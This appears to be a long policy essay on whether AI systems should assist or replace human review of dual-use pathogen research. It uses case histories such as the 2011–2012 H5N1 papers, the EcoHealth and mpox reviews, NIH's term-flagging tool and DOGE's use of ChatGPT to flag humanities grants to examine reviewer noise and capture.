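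The research on noise also supports better human procedures. Much of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's practical advice concerns what they call decision hygiene, such as having people score separate parts of a case independently before discussing it. Averaging nine independent judgments cuts noise to a third, since noise falls with the square root of the number of judges. A nine-member board whose members wrote down their scores before meeting could therefore get much of the consistency expected of an AI reviewer, at least if its members didn't all share the same background. But such a board could review only a small number of proposals, while an AI could read all of them.

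The most defensible version of AI decisions would therefore let a system clear only routine, low-risk work, as a few IBC members could under NIH's draft biosafety policy, and leave people to decide the cases in which risk and benefit are both large. The tuberculosis study would still go to a committee. The system would have to recognise dangerous proposals that look routine, and a mistake could go unnoticed because no human would have read the file.

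### Where the positions part

The three positions disagree on six points, most of which evidence can help to settle:

1. **Consistency.** If different committees already give similar answers to the same proposal, there is little noise for an AI reviewer to remove. If they differ widely, an applicant's result depends partly on which university reviews the work.
2. **Capture.** Local reviewers have ties to the applicant, and a national board depends on whoever appoints it. An AI system has no career to protect, but someone chooses, instructs and pays for it.
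3. **Accuracy.** Advocates of AI decisions need to show that the system misses fewer dangerous proposals than people do without stopping much more useful research. They also need an agreed way to tell which decisions were right.
4. **Reasons and appeal.** Rejected applicants want an explanation they can challenge, and the public wants to know why a risky study went ahead. Some of those reasons must stay secret, whoever decides.
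5. **Shared errors.** Hundreds of committees make different mistakes, so one may catch what another would miss. If they all rely on the same AI system, they could all miss the same dangerous proposal.
6. **Human checking.** AI assistance is safer than AI decisions only if people notice when the system is wrong. If committees nearly always accept its advice, the system is in effect making the decisions, and the committee's signature hides this.

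## How consistent human reviewers have been

When reviewers disagree about the same research, their disagreement counts as inconsistency, or noise, only if they had the same facts, the same rule and the same question. Otherwise, they may disagree because one saw data that the other lacked or because they applied different rules. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher overall than others. Pattern noise arises because judges disagree about which cases are worse, even if they are equally harsh overall. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case, which may depend on the time of day or the previous case.

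A single AI system with fixed settings could remove most noise of all three kinds, but not disagreements with other causes. New evidence should change a decision whether a person or an AI makes it, and when a rule is vague, someone must still choose between two readings. The best-documented disputes weren't designed to test for noise, so the noise in each has to be separated from these other causes.

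### The bird flu papers

In October 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, received two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but they had caught it from birds, and it did not spread easily between humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to predict how flu will behave in people. NIH had funded both studies. The board had to advise whether journals should publish the papers.

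The members spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanged hundreds of emails and held more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*. On November 21 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. The recommendation was unanimous, members wrote in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (2012).

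Four months later the board reversed its advice. On March 29 and 30, 2012, it considered revised versions of the papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the 18 voting members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. If all 18 took part in the November decision, all of them changed position on Kawaoka's paper and 12 did on Fouchier's.

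They had some good reasons for the reversal. In February both scientists had presented unpublished data at a closed World Health Organization meeting in Geneva. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne virus had not killed the ferrets, as he told reporters (CIDRAP News, *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, 2012). The board also heard new information about how H5N1 was evolving in nature, which suggested that the results might help health officials spot dangerous strains. Ignoring all this for the sake of consistency would have made the review worse.

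The board's options had also changed. NIH's director told the board in March that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up controlled access quickly. Members could now recommend only full publication or none. Several of them, including the acting chair, Paul Keim, still thought controlled access would have been best. Someone who ranked controlled access first, full publication second and no publication last would have voted for redaction in November and full publication in March without changing their mind about the danger.

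The reversal is weak evidence of occasion noise. The split vote in March is better evidence of noise between reviewers, because the 18 members had read the same manuscripts, questioned the same authors and attended the same classified briefing. The majority concluded that Fouchier's paper did not provide information that would allow misuse in the near term, but the minority found it "immediately and directly enabling". The majority thought the virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought it appeared to be about as dangerous as the natural strain it came from. The majority also expected the results to improve surveillance, whereas the minority feared that they might distract health workers from more important changes in wild viruses.

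These are mostly disagreements about facts and predictions, which more evidence might have settled. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, told *Nature* that he saw no new data suggesting the virus was less virulent and had too little time to assess results nobody had yet peer-reviewed. Keim said even the 12 who voted in favour were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

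Two members picked at random from the 18 would have agreed about Fouchier's paper only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. A random panel of five, the smallest IRE that the 2026 policy allows, would have had a majority against publication about 18% of the time. These figures come from one exceptionally hard case, and the members had influenced one another during two days of discussion. Still, they suggest that the outcome for the hardest proposals can depend on who sits on a small committee.

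A vote may also exaggerate disagreement. If two members rate the danger at 49 and 51 out of 100, they almost agree, but they will vote differently if each draws the line at 50. The public record of the March meeting contains votes and arguments but no individual scores, so readers can't tell how far apart the two groups were. Boards that want to know how consistent they are should record scores before they vote.

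Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, argued that NIH had given the members an unfair selection of the evidence, with an agenda and speakers chosen to produce the result it got. One of his complaints, made in a letter described in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), was that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research. Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, rejected the charge in a reply covered by CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and that NIH had found no comments from him on it. She also said that the board had been asked to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the originals.

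If Patterson is right, the two decisions don't conflict, because they concern different documents. But the revisions mostly clarified and explained the work, so this only partly explains why the decisions differed. Osterholm's complaint points to a source of inconsistency that a more consistent reviewer wouldn't remove, since an AI system given a one-sided file would return the same one-sided answer every time.

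The WHO meeting in Geneva in February recommended publishing both papers in full, while the NSABB still advised redacting them. Most participants at the WHO meeting were academic flu researchers, whereas the NSABB also included experts in national security and law. Such differences are partly predictable from who is on each panel, so whoever picks the members has some influence over the recommendation.

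The work had passed an even earlier review, as a proposal. An expert panel that NIH convened in 2006 recommended research into how bird flu might come to spread between people. The panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but one member recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Keim thinks they should have. The two reviews show that a project can satisfy every reviewer for years because nobody has asked about its main risk. They don't show that either group was inconsistent, because the 2006 panel was asking about containing a virus and the NSABB was asking about publishing information.

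In 2005, the board reviewed two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus and recommended publishing both in full. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, estimates that the virus killed around 50 million people. Keim later said that the work raised many of the same issues as the bird flu papers, that he wished the board had taken longer, and that he had some regrets about the decision. Reconstructing an extinct agent is now one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. With a searchable record of past decisions, like the one Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose for ethics boards, the board would at least have had to explain why it treated the bird flu papers more strictly.

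### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government decided that Fouchier also needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*, an American journal. European Union rules on dual-use exports cover technical information about certain pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu, but exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. According to Enemark, no European government had before required a licence for submitting a manuscript to a journal. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence on April 27, 2012.

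Erasmus challenged the requirement in court, arguing that Fouchier's study was basic research and that his methods were already well known. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. The judges found that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", so the study went beyond basic research. They added that courts should read the exemptions narrowly and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013).

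An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether it was correct, so the only ruling on what "basic research" means has no legal force. The appeal judges held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Erasmus already had its licence. The political scientist Koos van der Bruggen says in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) that most people assumed researchers still needed a licence. A scientist who disagreed would have to go to court before applying for one.

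Van der Bruggen also noticed that Fouchier called the work fundamental research when the exemption was at stake, but at other times said it was meant to help prevent or treat bird flu. Both descriptions could be true, since much of modern biology tries to understand a disease in order to treat it. That makes "basic research" a poor category for consistent decisions. An AI reviewer reading Fouchier's documents could have classified the study either way, depending on which description it gave more weight.

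The list of pathogens was easier to apply but produced odd results. Fouchier told CIDRAP News in 2013 that the ruling would not affect his planned work on H7N9, another bird flu virus, because the European list didn't mention it. H7N9 had already infected 135 people in China that year and killed 43 of them. Every official would have given the same answer about whether the list named H7N9, but that answer had little to do with how dangerous the research was.

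By the end of April 2012, the NSABB, the WHO meeting and the Dutch government had all accepted publication. Enemark thinks the Dutch government, like the NSABB in March, had too few choices because it could only allow full publication or censor the paper. He proposes a permit for sharing sensitive findings with selected recipients. More options would also make disagreements less drastic, since two officials who differ slightly about a risk could choose neighbouring options instead of opposite ones.

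### Four reviews in seven years

The American P3CO framework should have provided a cleaner test of consistency. It had one review group and eight written criteria, and it lasted from 2017 until the government's 2024 policy superseded it. But the group reviewed only four projects. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page kept by the health department's preparedness office, gives these outcomes:

| Project referred | Review group's conclusion | What NIH did |
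|---|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects) | Acceptable, with changes to increase benefits and reduce risks | Released the money in 2019 |
| 2019 | Work on enhanced pathogens not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the other parts |
| 2024 | Work on enhanced pathogens not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

The decisions may have been consistent. One criterion was that no feasible and equally effective method would carry less risk, and the group found that the two 2018 projects met it. According to GAO, NIH funded the 2019 project after its scientists switched to methods that didn't involve enhanced pathogens, which suggests that a safer approach was available. All three projects involved flu viruses, so the difference in methods could explain the different results. The public can't check this because the department did not explain how the group applied its criteria and keeps the details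 of the unfunded 2024 proposal private.

Even the official descriptions of the 2019 decision vary. GAO reported that the review group found the project acceptable with additional measures to reduce risk, while ASPR describes the work on enhanced pathogens as unacceptable as proposed. Both may describe the same conclusion, that the project was acceptable only with changes. But anyone using past decisions to train or test an AI reviewer would have to label the project a pass or a fail, and the label would depend on which agency's account they used.

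Funding agencies made the more important judgments, because the review group could consider only projects they referred to it. All three projects it had received by September 2022 came from NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID. The health department told agencies to refer any proposal that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the department had never said what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The framework pointed readers to examples in an earlier NSABB report, but those mostly repeated the definition.

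Experts and officials read the phrase differently. One expert told GAO that it could mean the outcome was more likely than not or that it was certain. Officials at the health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) acknowledged that the wording was open to subjective interpretation. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined, but NIAID had told its staff in its own written guidance to err on the side of inclusion.

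Suppose everyone agreed that a project had a 30% chance of producing such a pathogen. A reader who required certainty or a likelihood above 50% wouldn't refer it, but a NIAID employee following the institute's guidance probably would. The rule itself creates this level noise, which would arise even if every official were a perfect forecaster. A clearer threshold would fix it. An AI system would apply a threshold of 30% or 50% more uniformly than dozens of officials could, but someone would have to choose the number.

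GAO recommended that the department work with its agencies to define the phrase. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. Three years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (January 2026) found that the department had not carried out the recommendation as of December 2025. The 2026 policy doesn't put a number on "non-trivial likelihood" either.

Nobody outside the agencies knows how many borderline projects never reached the review group. When NIAID's internal committee decided that a proposal needed departmental review, the researchers could go ahead with the review, change or remove the risky work, or submit a new proposal. Some may have chosen to avoid the review, and their proposals would not be among the four published cases. A fair test of consistency would therefore have to include the screening as well as the reviews. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported about 200 to 300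 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins covered by the older DURC policies. Most would not have qualified for P3CO, but the figure gives some idea of how many screening judgments were made for so few reviews.

### The suspensions of 2025

In a more recent dispute, two groups inside one agency applied the same definition. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gives that definition, which determined what research fell under the pause President Trump ordered in May 2025. It covered research that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, which are almost the same as the seven in the 2026 policy.

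NIH's leaders asked NIAID for a list of projects, and what happened next is disputed. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it had asked for projects that might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It said NIAID staff identified those projects but then "inappropriately" judged which ones really met the definition, and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list so that NIH could pause every project on it and make final decisions later, under the new policy.

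Critics describe the same events as officials overruling experts. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research by the group's count, which was higher than earlier press counts. Memoli also sent the White House a letter flagging another 172 awards for possible suspension.

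The group argued that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium resists drugs, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium. NIH had flagged 12 of the suspended studies under the outcome concerning resistance. The group also weighed the risk of the research against that of the disease, which killed 1.3 million people in a year. In its statement, NIH did not dispute that the studies were useful. It read the order to mean that usefulness should be considered in the final decision and was no reason to leave a project off the list.

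Both accounts could be largely accurate. Staff who thought they had to find dangerous research would leave out a study they judged safe, while leaders who wanted everything that might qualify would put it back. A sensible system might use both thresholds, the broader one for screening and the stricter one for the final decision. But NIH stopped a laboratory's funding over a false alarm in screening, which would normally only give a committee more to read.

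The wording of the order may have made matters worse. Its opening sentence described dangerous gain-of-function research as work that increases a pathogen's transmissibility or ability to cause disease, but the list of outcomes that followed was broader. A study that produced drug-resistant bacteria without making them more harmful or contagious in other ways would match the list but arguably not the opening sentence. Nothing public shows that NIAID staff reasoned this way, but two careful readers could easily have reached different conclusions about the tuberculosis proposal.

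In September 2026, more than a year after the 40 projects were suspended, 虎嗅网 reported that they were still on hold and that NIH had paused at least several more. Some of the paused studies examined the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses and didn't use pathogens directly. The projects are waiting for the ITPRB. ASPR has announced that a federally funded research centre will administer the panel, but it has posted no reviews so far.

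Until the panel rules, nobody can say whether the staff or the leaders sorted the projects more accurately. An AI system could have helped with part of the dispute by classifying every award under both readings of the order and showing officials which classifications changed. It would also have made either reading easier to impose on the whole agency. NIAID's staff slowed the process by using their own judgment, which may look like inconsistency to the director's office but like a safeguard to the scientists who kept their funding for a few more weeks.

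### Local committees

Evidence about local committees is patchier, and much of it concerns whether they do their job at all. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group that opposed biological weapons, published *Mandate for Failure*, a survey that asked several hundred IBCs for their meeting minutes. Some committees rarely met or had never met, and many could not supply useful minutes. The group was a critic of the system, and its findings are more than 20 years old. They are also weak evidence about noise, since a committee that doesn't meet makes no judgments to compare. But they suggest that the quality of review once varied a great deal between institutions following the same NIH guidelines.

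Some reviewers now work in a more structured way. GAO found that the IBCs and IREs at the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and NIH use checklists and forms to assess the agencies' own laboratory projects. The CDC's and NIH's committees also discuss the work with the researchers. A checklist makes a committee less likely to overlook a question that another would ask, although members may still answer it differently.

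A 2022 dispute at Boston University shows how far a local committee and a federal agency can differ about the same experiment. That October, scientists there posted a study of a modified version of the virus that causes COVID-19. The university said that its IBC and the city's public health commission had approved the work. Emily Erbelding, a NIAID official, told the health news site STAT that the researchers had not cleared the work with NIAID and that the institute would have wanted to discuss it beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to tell NIAID because it had paid for the experiments itself, and NIAID's grants had only helped to develop the tools and methods.

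The disagreement over who had to be told was about the scope of the rules, and a better risk assessment wouldn't have resolved it. There was also a scientific disagreement about whether the study counted as gain-of-function research. The modified virus made mice sicker than the Omicron variant did, but less sick than the original 2020 strain did, so it had gained virulence only relative to Omicron. Reviewers who agree on every measurement will still give conflicting answers if the definition doesn't specify a baseline, and an AI reviewer would have to choose one too.

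### Measured disagreement in grant review

All these cases attracted attention because people disagreed, so they can't show how often reviewers disagree in general. Measuring that requires giving the same proposals to several independent reviewers. Researchers have done this for NIH grant review, which provides an indirect guide.

*Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 real applications for cancer research. Several reviewers scored each application, all with the same instructions. They showed essentially no agreement about quality; on average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications. The reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into numbers, so one might give a good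 score despite listing many faults while another gave a poor score after listing a few.

The result probably overstates how much reviewers disagree about dual-use research. NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so they were all fairly strong, and small differences in quality are hard to detect. Dual-use proposals vary much more. Almost any reviewer would approve a study of how yeast ferments sugar and reject an attempt to revive smallpox. Classifying a proposal under a written definition is also a narrower task than judging its scientific merit, although the American definitions leave plenty of room for interpretation.

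Easy cases can also inflate measures of agreement. Suppose two committees review 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are plainly harmless. If they agree on all of those and each toss a coin for the other 50, they will still agree about 97.5% of the time. That figure would be accurate, but it would hide that the decisions on difficult proposals were random. Studies of agreement and tests of AI reviewers should therefore report results for borderline cases separately.

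Discussion doesn't necessarily make reviewers more consistent. In an earlier paper from the same project, *"Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score"* (2017), Pier and colleagues compared the scores of four panels before and after they met to discuss the same applications. Reviewers within each panel agreed more after talking, but the panels agreed less with one another, as each had settled on its own standard. If IREs behave the same way, two committees may each be confident in their members' shared judgment of the same proposal and still disagree with each other.

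Universities could find out fairly cheaply how consistent reviewers are. NIH now requires them to post IBC minutes online and, according to GAO, publishes the membership of every active committee registered with NIH. Some gene therapy trials take place at many hospitals, and NIH's guidelines require an IBC to approve the work at each site. Where different committees review the same protocol, researchers could compare the risks each committee identifies and the conditions it imposes. That would measure inconsistency in biosafety review, where the questions are more technical than in dual-use review. To measure it in dual-use review, several IREs would have to agree to assess the same proposals independently, including some on which they expect to disagree.

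## Who influences the reviewers

Giving the same proposals to several IREs would show how much the committees disagree, but not whether they share a bias. A review body is captured when it serves the people it reviews, or whoever appoints or funds it, instead of its stated purpose. A captured body can be perfectly consistent, and averaging more of its judgments won't remove the bias that capture causes. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. Someone who has studied flu for 30 years may sincerely think flu research safer and more valuable than an outsider would.

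Reviewers can be captured through the profession they share with applicants. They usually come from the same field because few other people understand the work. The May 2026 minutes of NIH's Maryland biosafety committee list members by specialty, including virology and recombinant techniques (NIH 2026). At a January meeting of another NIH committee, according to its minutes, the chair reminded members to declare conflicts of interest as each project came up. Such declarations, like the ITPRB's conflict-of-interest rules, can exclude a member with a stake in a particular project, but they can't remove the interest all the members share in keeping their field well funded and lightly regulated.

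The second source of influence is the funder. An agency that chose a project, paid for it and praised it to Congress has reasons not to find later that it was dangerous. The third is political direction. NIH's leaders came close to this in 2025, when they overruled the staff who had shortened the list of suspect projects. Elected governments are entitled to set research policy, so a political order counts as capture only when it diverts a review from its stated purpose, for instance by sparing a favoured university or punishing a critic.

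Capture is hard to tell from error, because either can let a dangerous study through. The direction of the mistakes is one clue. Suppose an audit found 20 wrong decisions. If about half were too lenient and half too strict, carelessness could explain them. If 18 were too lenient, chance would be a poor explanation, since 20 coin tosses produce 18 or more heads only about once in 5,000 tries. But a rule to approve when in doubt would produce the same pattern without capture. Better evidence would link the leniency to an improper interest, for example if reviewers treated similar proposals differently depending on who submitted them, or dropped an objection once they learned whose grant was at stake. Concealment is also evidence of capture, although people hide honest mistakes too.

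### The 2016 coronavirus review

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for research expected to make flu, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. An informal group of senior NIAID scientists advised on which projects the pause covered. In 2016 they considered work that EcoHealth Alliance proposed to do at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Their emails became public through a lawsuit by a group that campaigns on risky pathogen research. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* quotes them at length. The article is hostile to NIH, but the emails it quotes give more information than its headline does.

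In its progress report that May, EcoHealth disclosed that its Chinese partners had already made two hybrid viruses from bat coronaviruses related to SARS. EcoHealth wanted to test how infectious they were and to make others related to MERS. Erik Stemmy, the NIAID officer responsible for the grant, and Jenny Greer, a grants specialist, asked whether the pause applied. Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, replied that the viruses were "SARS-like" and therefore exempt, and that the main one had never been shown to infect people. He promised that the researchers would stop and notify NIH if any hybrid became more harmful. He cited a paper published three months earlier but left out its conclusion that viruses of this kind could infect people directly.

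Stemmy sent Daszak's assurances to more than a dozen colleagues and asked for their concerns. After a reminder, Linda Lambert, who headed the respiratory diseases branch, answered that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She saw some potential for gain of function in the MERS work but thought Daszak had the right safeguards. Several others replied in a line or less that they agreed or had no concerns. On July 7 Greer sent EcoHealth a letter allowing the work, on condition that all experiments stop if a virus showed a tenfold increase in growth.

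Irene Glowinski, one of those who had agreed, had already asked whether any of the money was going to China (most of it was). After the letter went out, she had second thoughts and asked whether somebody needed to approve the Wuhan laboratory's containment. Her question led a colleague, Dennis Dixon, to consider whether a hybrid containing a SARS gene needed clearance under the federal program for especially dangerous agents. He decided that if it was only one gene and not the sole cause of disease, it "should be OK". Nobody checked with the CDC, which helps run that program.

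The reviewers' prediction was wrong. EcoHealth later reported that, in mice carrying human genes, one hybrid was far more infectious than the original virus and at times exceeded NIH's limit. The viruses in these experiments were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. But the condition in Greer's letter hadn't worked. The health department suspended the grant in 2024, partly because EcoHealth had failed to stop and report the result immediately, and has since barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

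NIH has defended the original decision. Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID at the time, told Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition of research covered by the pause. In an October 2021 letter to Congress, Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, wrote that the bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans and that the result in mice was unexpected. He blamed EcoHealth for not reporting the result promptly.

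Official investigations have mostly criticised NIH's supervision of the grant. *An Evaluation of the Evidence Surrounding EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.'s Research Activities* (2024), a report by the Republican majority's staff on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, accused the government of a lack of oversight. Announcing the report, the House Oversight Committee called NIH's oversight inadequate and said Daszak had wilfully broken the terms of the grant. The health department's inspector general had already examined NIH's oversight in a report covered by The Intercept (2023), which the House Oversight Committee Democrats described as exhaustive. Poor supervision of a grant is serious, but it isn't evidence of whose interests the supervisors served.

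The emails contain some signs of capture. The scientists who answered worked for the institute funding the project and took their main facts from the applicant. Stemmy also reassured Glowinski by citing the Wuhan institute's standing as a major virology centre, which a less famous laboratory couldn't have relied on. However, Stemmy and Greer raised the problem themselves, though the grant was their responsibility, and Glowinski kept asking awkward questions after the decision. In the exchanges that U.S. Right to Know quotes, nobody mentions protecting the institute or doing EcoHealth a favour.

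Even the critics who read the emails for U.S. Right to Know disagree about how to explain them. Steve Massey, a bioinformatics professor at the University of Puerto Rico, concluded that the reviewers lacked the scientific background to challenge Daszak's claims, which would make the decision an error. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University called Lambert's reading a "deliberate misrepresentation" of a pause that named SARS viruses. Showing that it was deliberate would require evidence that Lambert believed the pause applied, and no quoted email provides it. It would be most useful to compare this decision with the group's others. The case for capture would be much stronger if the group read the pause broadly for little-known applicants and narrowly for prominent ones.

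An AI reviewer would have had no working relationship with EcoHealth. With access to the scientific literature, it could have found the conclusion that Daszak left out. But if officials had given it only his letter and asked whether "SARS-like" viruses were SARS viruses, it could easily have agreed with Lambert.

### The mpox proposal

In the mpox case, the applicant, the funder and the reviewers all belonged to NIH. Bernard Moss, a veteran NIAID virologist, told *Science* magazine in September 2022 that he planned an experiment to learn why one type of mpox is deadlier than another. Critics feared the resulting virus would be as deadly as one type and spread as easily as the other. The House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation in October 2022, and its Republican staff published an interim report in June 2024.

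The report's main charge concerns what officials told Congress about the experiment, which NIH's biosafety committee had approved on June 30, 2015. In two letters and a meeting between April and September 2023, the health department and NIAID scientists, including Moss, maintained that nobody had formally proposed or planned it, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents*. The department acknowledged the approval in March 2024, after what Axios (2024) describes as repeated denials. Staff from both parties saw the documents the next day, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Documents Catch NIH Officials Misleading Science Writers*, published by disinformationchronicle, a newsletter critical of NIH. The approval is therefore better established than most claims in partisan investigations.

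The department replied that the experiment never took place. In The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*, a spokesperson said the committee knew this and was "looking for an issue where there isn't one". The committee's staff answered that they had received no documents to support the claim. A laboratory can't easily prove that it didn't do something, but notebooks or emails from the time might have shown when Moss dropped the plan. U.S. Right to Know's *Fauci's institute hid mpox gain-of-function plans from Congress and the media* reports that a separate federal approval for work combining the two types of virus was revoked in May 2023, during the investigation.

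The newsletter wrongly accused NIAID of giving the news site STAT a false statement that there had been no formal proposal. STAT had attributed the statement to a NIAID spokesperson, but later corrected its story to say that the health department had sent it to Republican lawmakers in April 2023. The statement was still false, but department officials may have been repeating what NIAID told them without checking eight-year-old minutes. The committee suspected that NIAID officials had misled their superiors.

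This is better evidence of an institution protecting itself than anything in the 2016 emails, but it dates from long after the review and doesn't show why the biosafety committee approved the proposal in 2015. The members may simply have answered the question they were given, whether the containment was adequate. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project* also reports that the experiment would not have met the regulatory definition of gain-of-function research, because mpox did not count as a potential pandemic pathogen. A gap like this in the rules can let a project through even if every reviewer is independent.

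The committee's broader objection, which doesn't depend on anyone having lied, was that federal policy left agencies such as NIAID with the main responsibility for overseeing research they fund, which most other industries would treat as a conflict of interest. The staff wanted to move final approval to a "wholly independent" body that would publish its decisions, according to ASCP's *House Republicans Pushing To Crack Down On "Gain-Of-Function" Research By NIH* (2024). The Washington Examiner reported another option, which was to give the power to the health secretary's office. That would reduce the funding institute's control over the decision, but because the secretary is a political appointee, it would also give the White House a more direct way to influence the reviewer.

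An AI reviewer wouldn't have prevented the false statements to Congress. NIH already had written minutes of the approval, and its officials either didn't look for them or didn't disclose them.

### NIH's text-scanning tool

The text-scanning software that NIH staff use on grants is the closest working example of automated political direction in American biomedical funding, though it is unrelated to biosafety.

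The guidance behind NIH's term-flagging tool dates from December 12, 2025, according to *Putting Cures Out of Reach* (2026), a report by the Senate HELP Committee minority staff for Senator Bernie Sanders that is strongly critical of the administration. The guidance covers funding announcements, applications, existing grants and research in NIH's own laboratories. When the tool, which one of NIH's institutes maintains, flags a term, staff must evaluate the project by hand and class it as acceptable, possibly modifiable or unacceptable. They renegotiate modifiable projects with the researchers and terminate unacceptable ones. NOTUS's *'Graveyard for Grants'* describes how some grants that pass then wait weeks or months for senior leaders to sign off.

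The Senate report includes a list of terms compiled by NIH staff. *Fact Check, Part 3*, from 27unihted, a newsletter by current and former NIH staff, explains that they had no official list and drew the terms from grants flagged at four institutes between fall 2025 and early 2026. The list may therefore differ from the one in the software. Besides expected phrases such as "health equity" and "structural racism", it contains "hurricane", "adolescent", "Koreans" and "COVID". Some entries are fragments, such as "minorit", which catches both "minority" and "minorities". The newsletter says NIH later dropped many names of racial and ethnic groups but was still flagging "Latinx" in mid-April 2026.

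*The New York Times* reported that the tool scanned for about 235 terms and flagged as many as half of grants, according to a summary by AAU, an association of research universities. Staff then had to document how each flagged project would change or why it already fitted NIH's priorities. In May 2026 a program director told *Government Executive* that if a document contained "diverse perspectives", for example, staff had to justify "diverse" or the researcher had to replace it, perhaps with "various perspectives". The director didn't know who finally decided whether a flagged word was acceptable.

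NIH's leaders describe the process differently. A health department spokesman told NOTUS that the tool was meant to uphold "gold-standard scientific rigor", but didn't answer questions about which terms it flags or whether it uses AI. NIH told Government Executive that funding depends on scientific merit, public health priorities, available money and federal requirements. According to R&D World, the department has called claims that NIH issued a list of banned words "unequivocally false". NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said it was against his orders when an employee told him that staff were being asked to remove words from applications.

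These denials may be true, since a flagged term leads to extra review and not always to rejection. The guidance that NOTUS obtained even warns staff that they are "not just 'changing words'" but renegotiating the substance of projects. Still, researchers who want funding have an obvious reason to change the words. In Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*, Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, describes comparing the titles of continuing grants in 2024 and 2025. Titles don't normally change from year to year. Among the 777 awards he examined, some titles had trivial edits, such as corrected typos, but others had lost very specific words. Berg advises the foundation, which campaigns against the administration's science policies, but anyone can repeat the comparison with NIH's public database. Most of these changes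 came before the December guidance, so they show the effect of the wider campaign and not of the tool alone.

A word filter of this kind matches characters and ignores their meaning. A filter for "transmissibility" would flag a study of face masks that mentioned the word, but miss a dangerous proposal that used a synonym. A language model can often recognise an idea however the applicant words it, and can tell research that reduces transmission from research that increases it. This makes the model harder to evade, but also makes its decisions harder to predict. Anyone with the filter's full list of terms could work out exactly which documents it would flag. Reading a language model's instructions doesn't allow such exact predictions, because the result also depends on how the model interprets them.

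### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A language model has already helped select federal grants for cancellation, though not in science. In March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, were looking for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a federal court ruling, reconstructs what they did from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

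Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of projects that the agency's staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). For each one, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, the recovery of ancient Jewish texts and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs.

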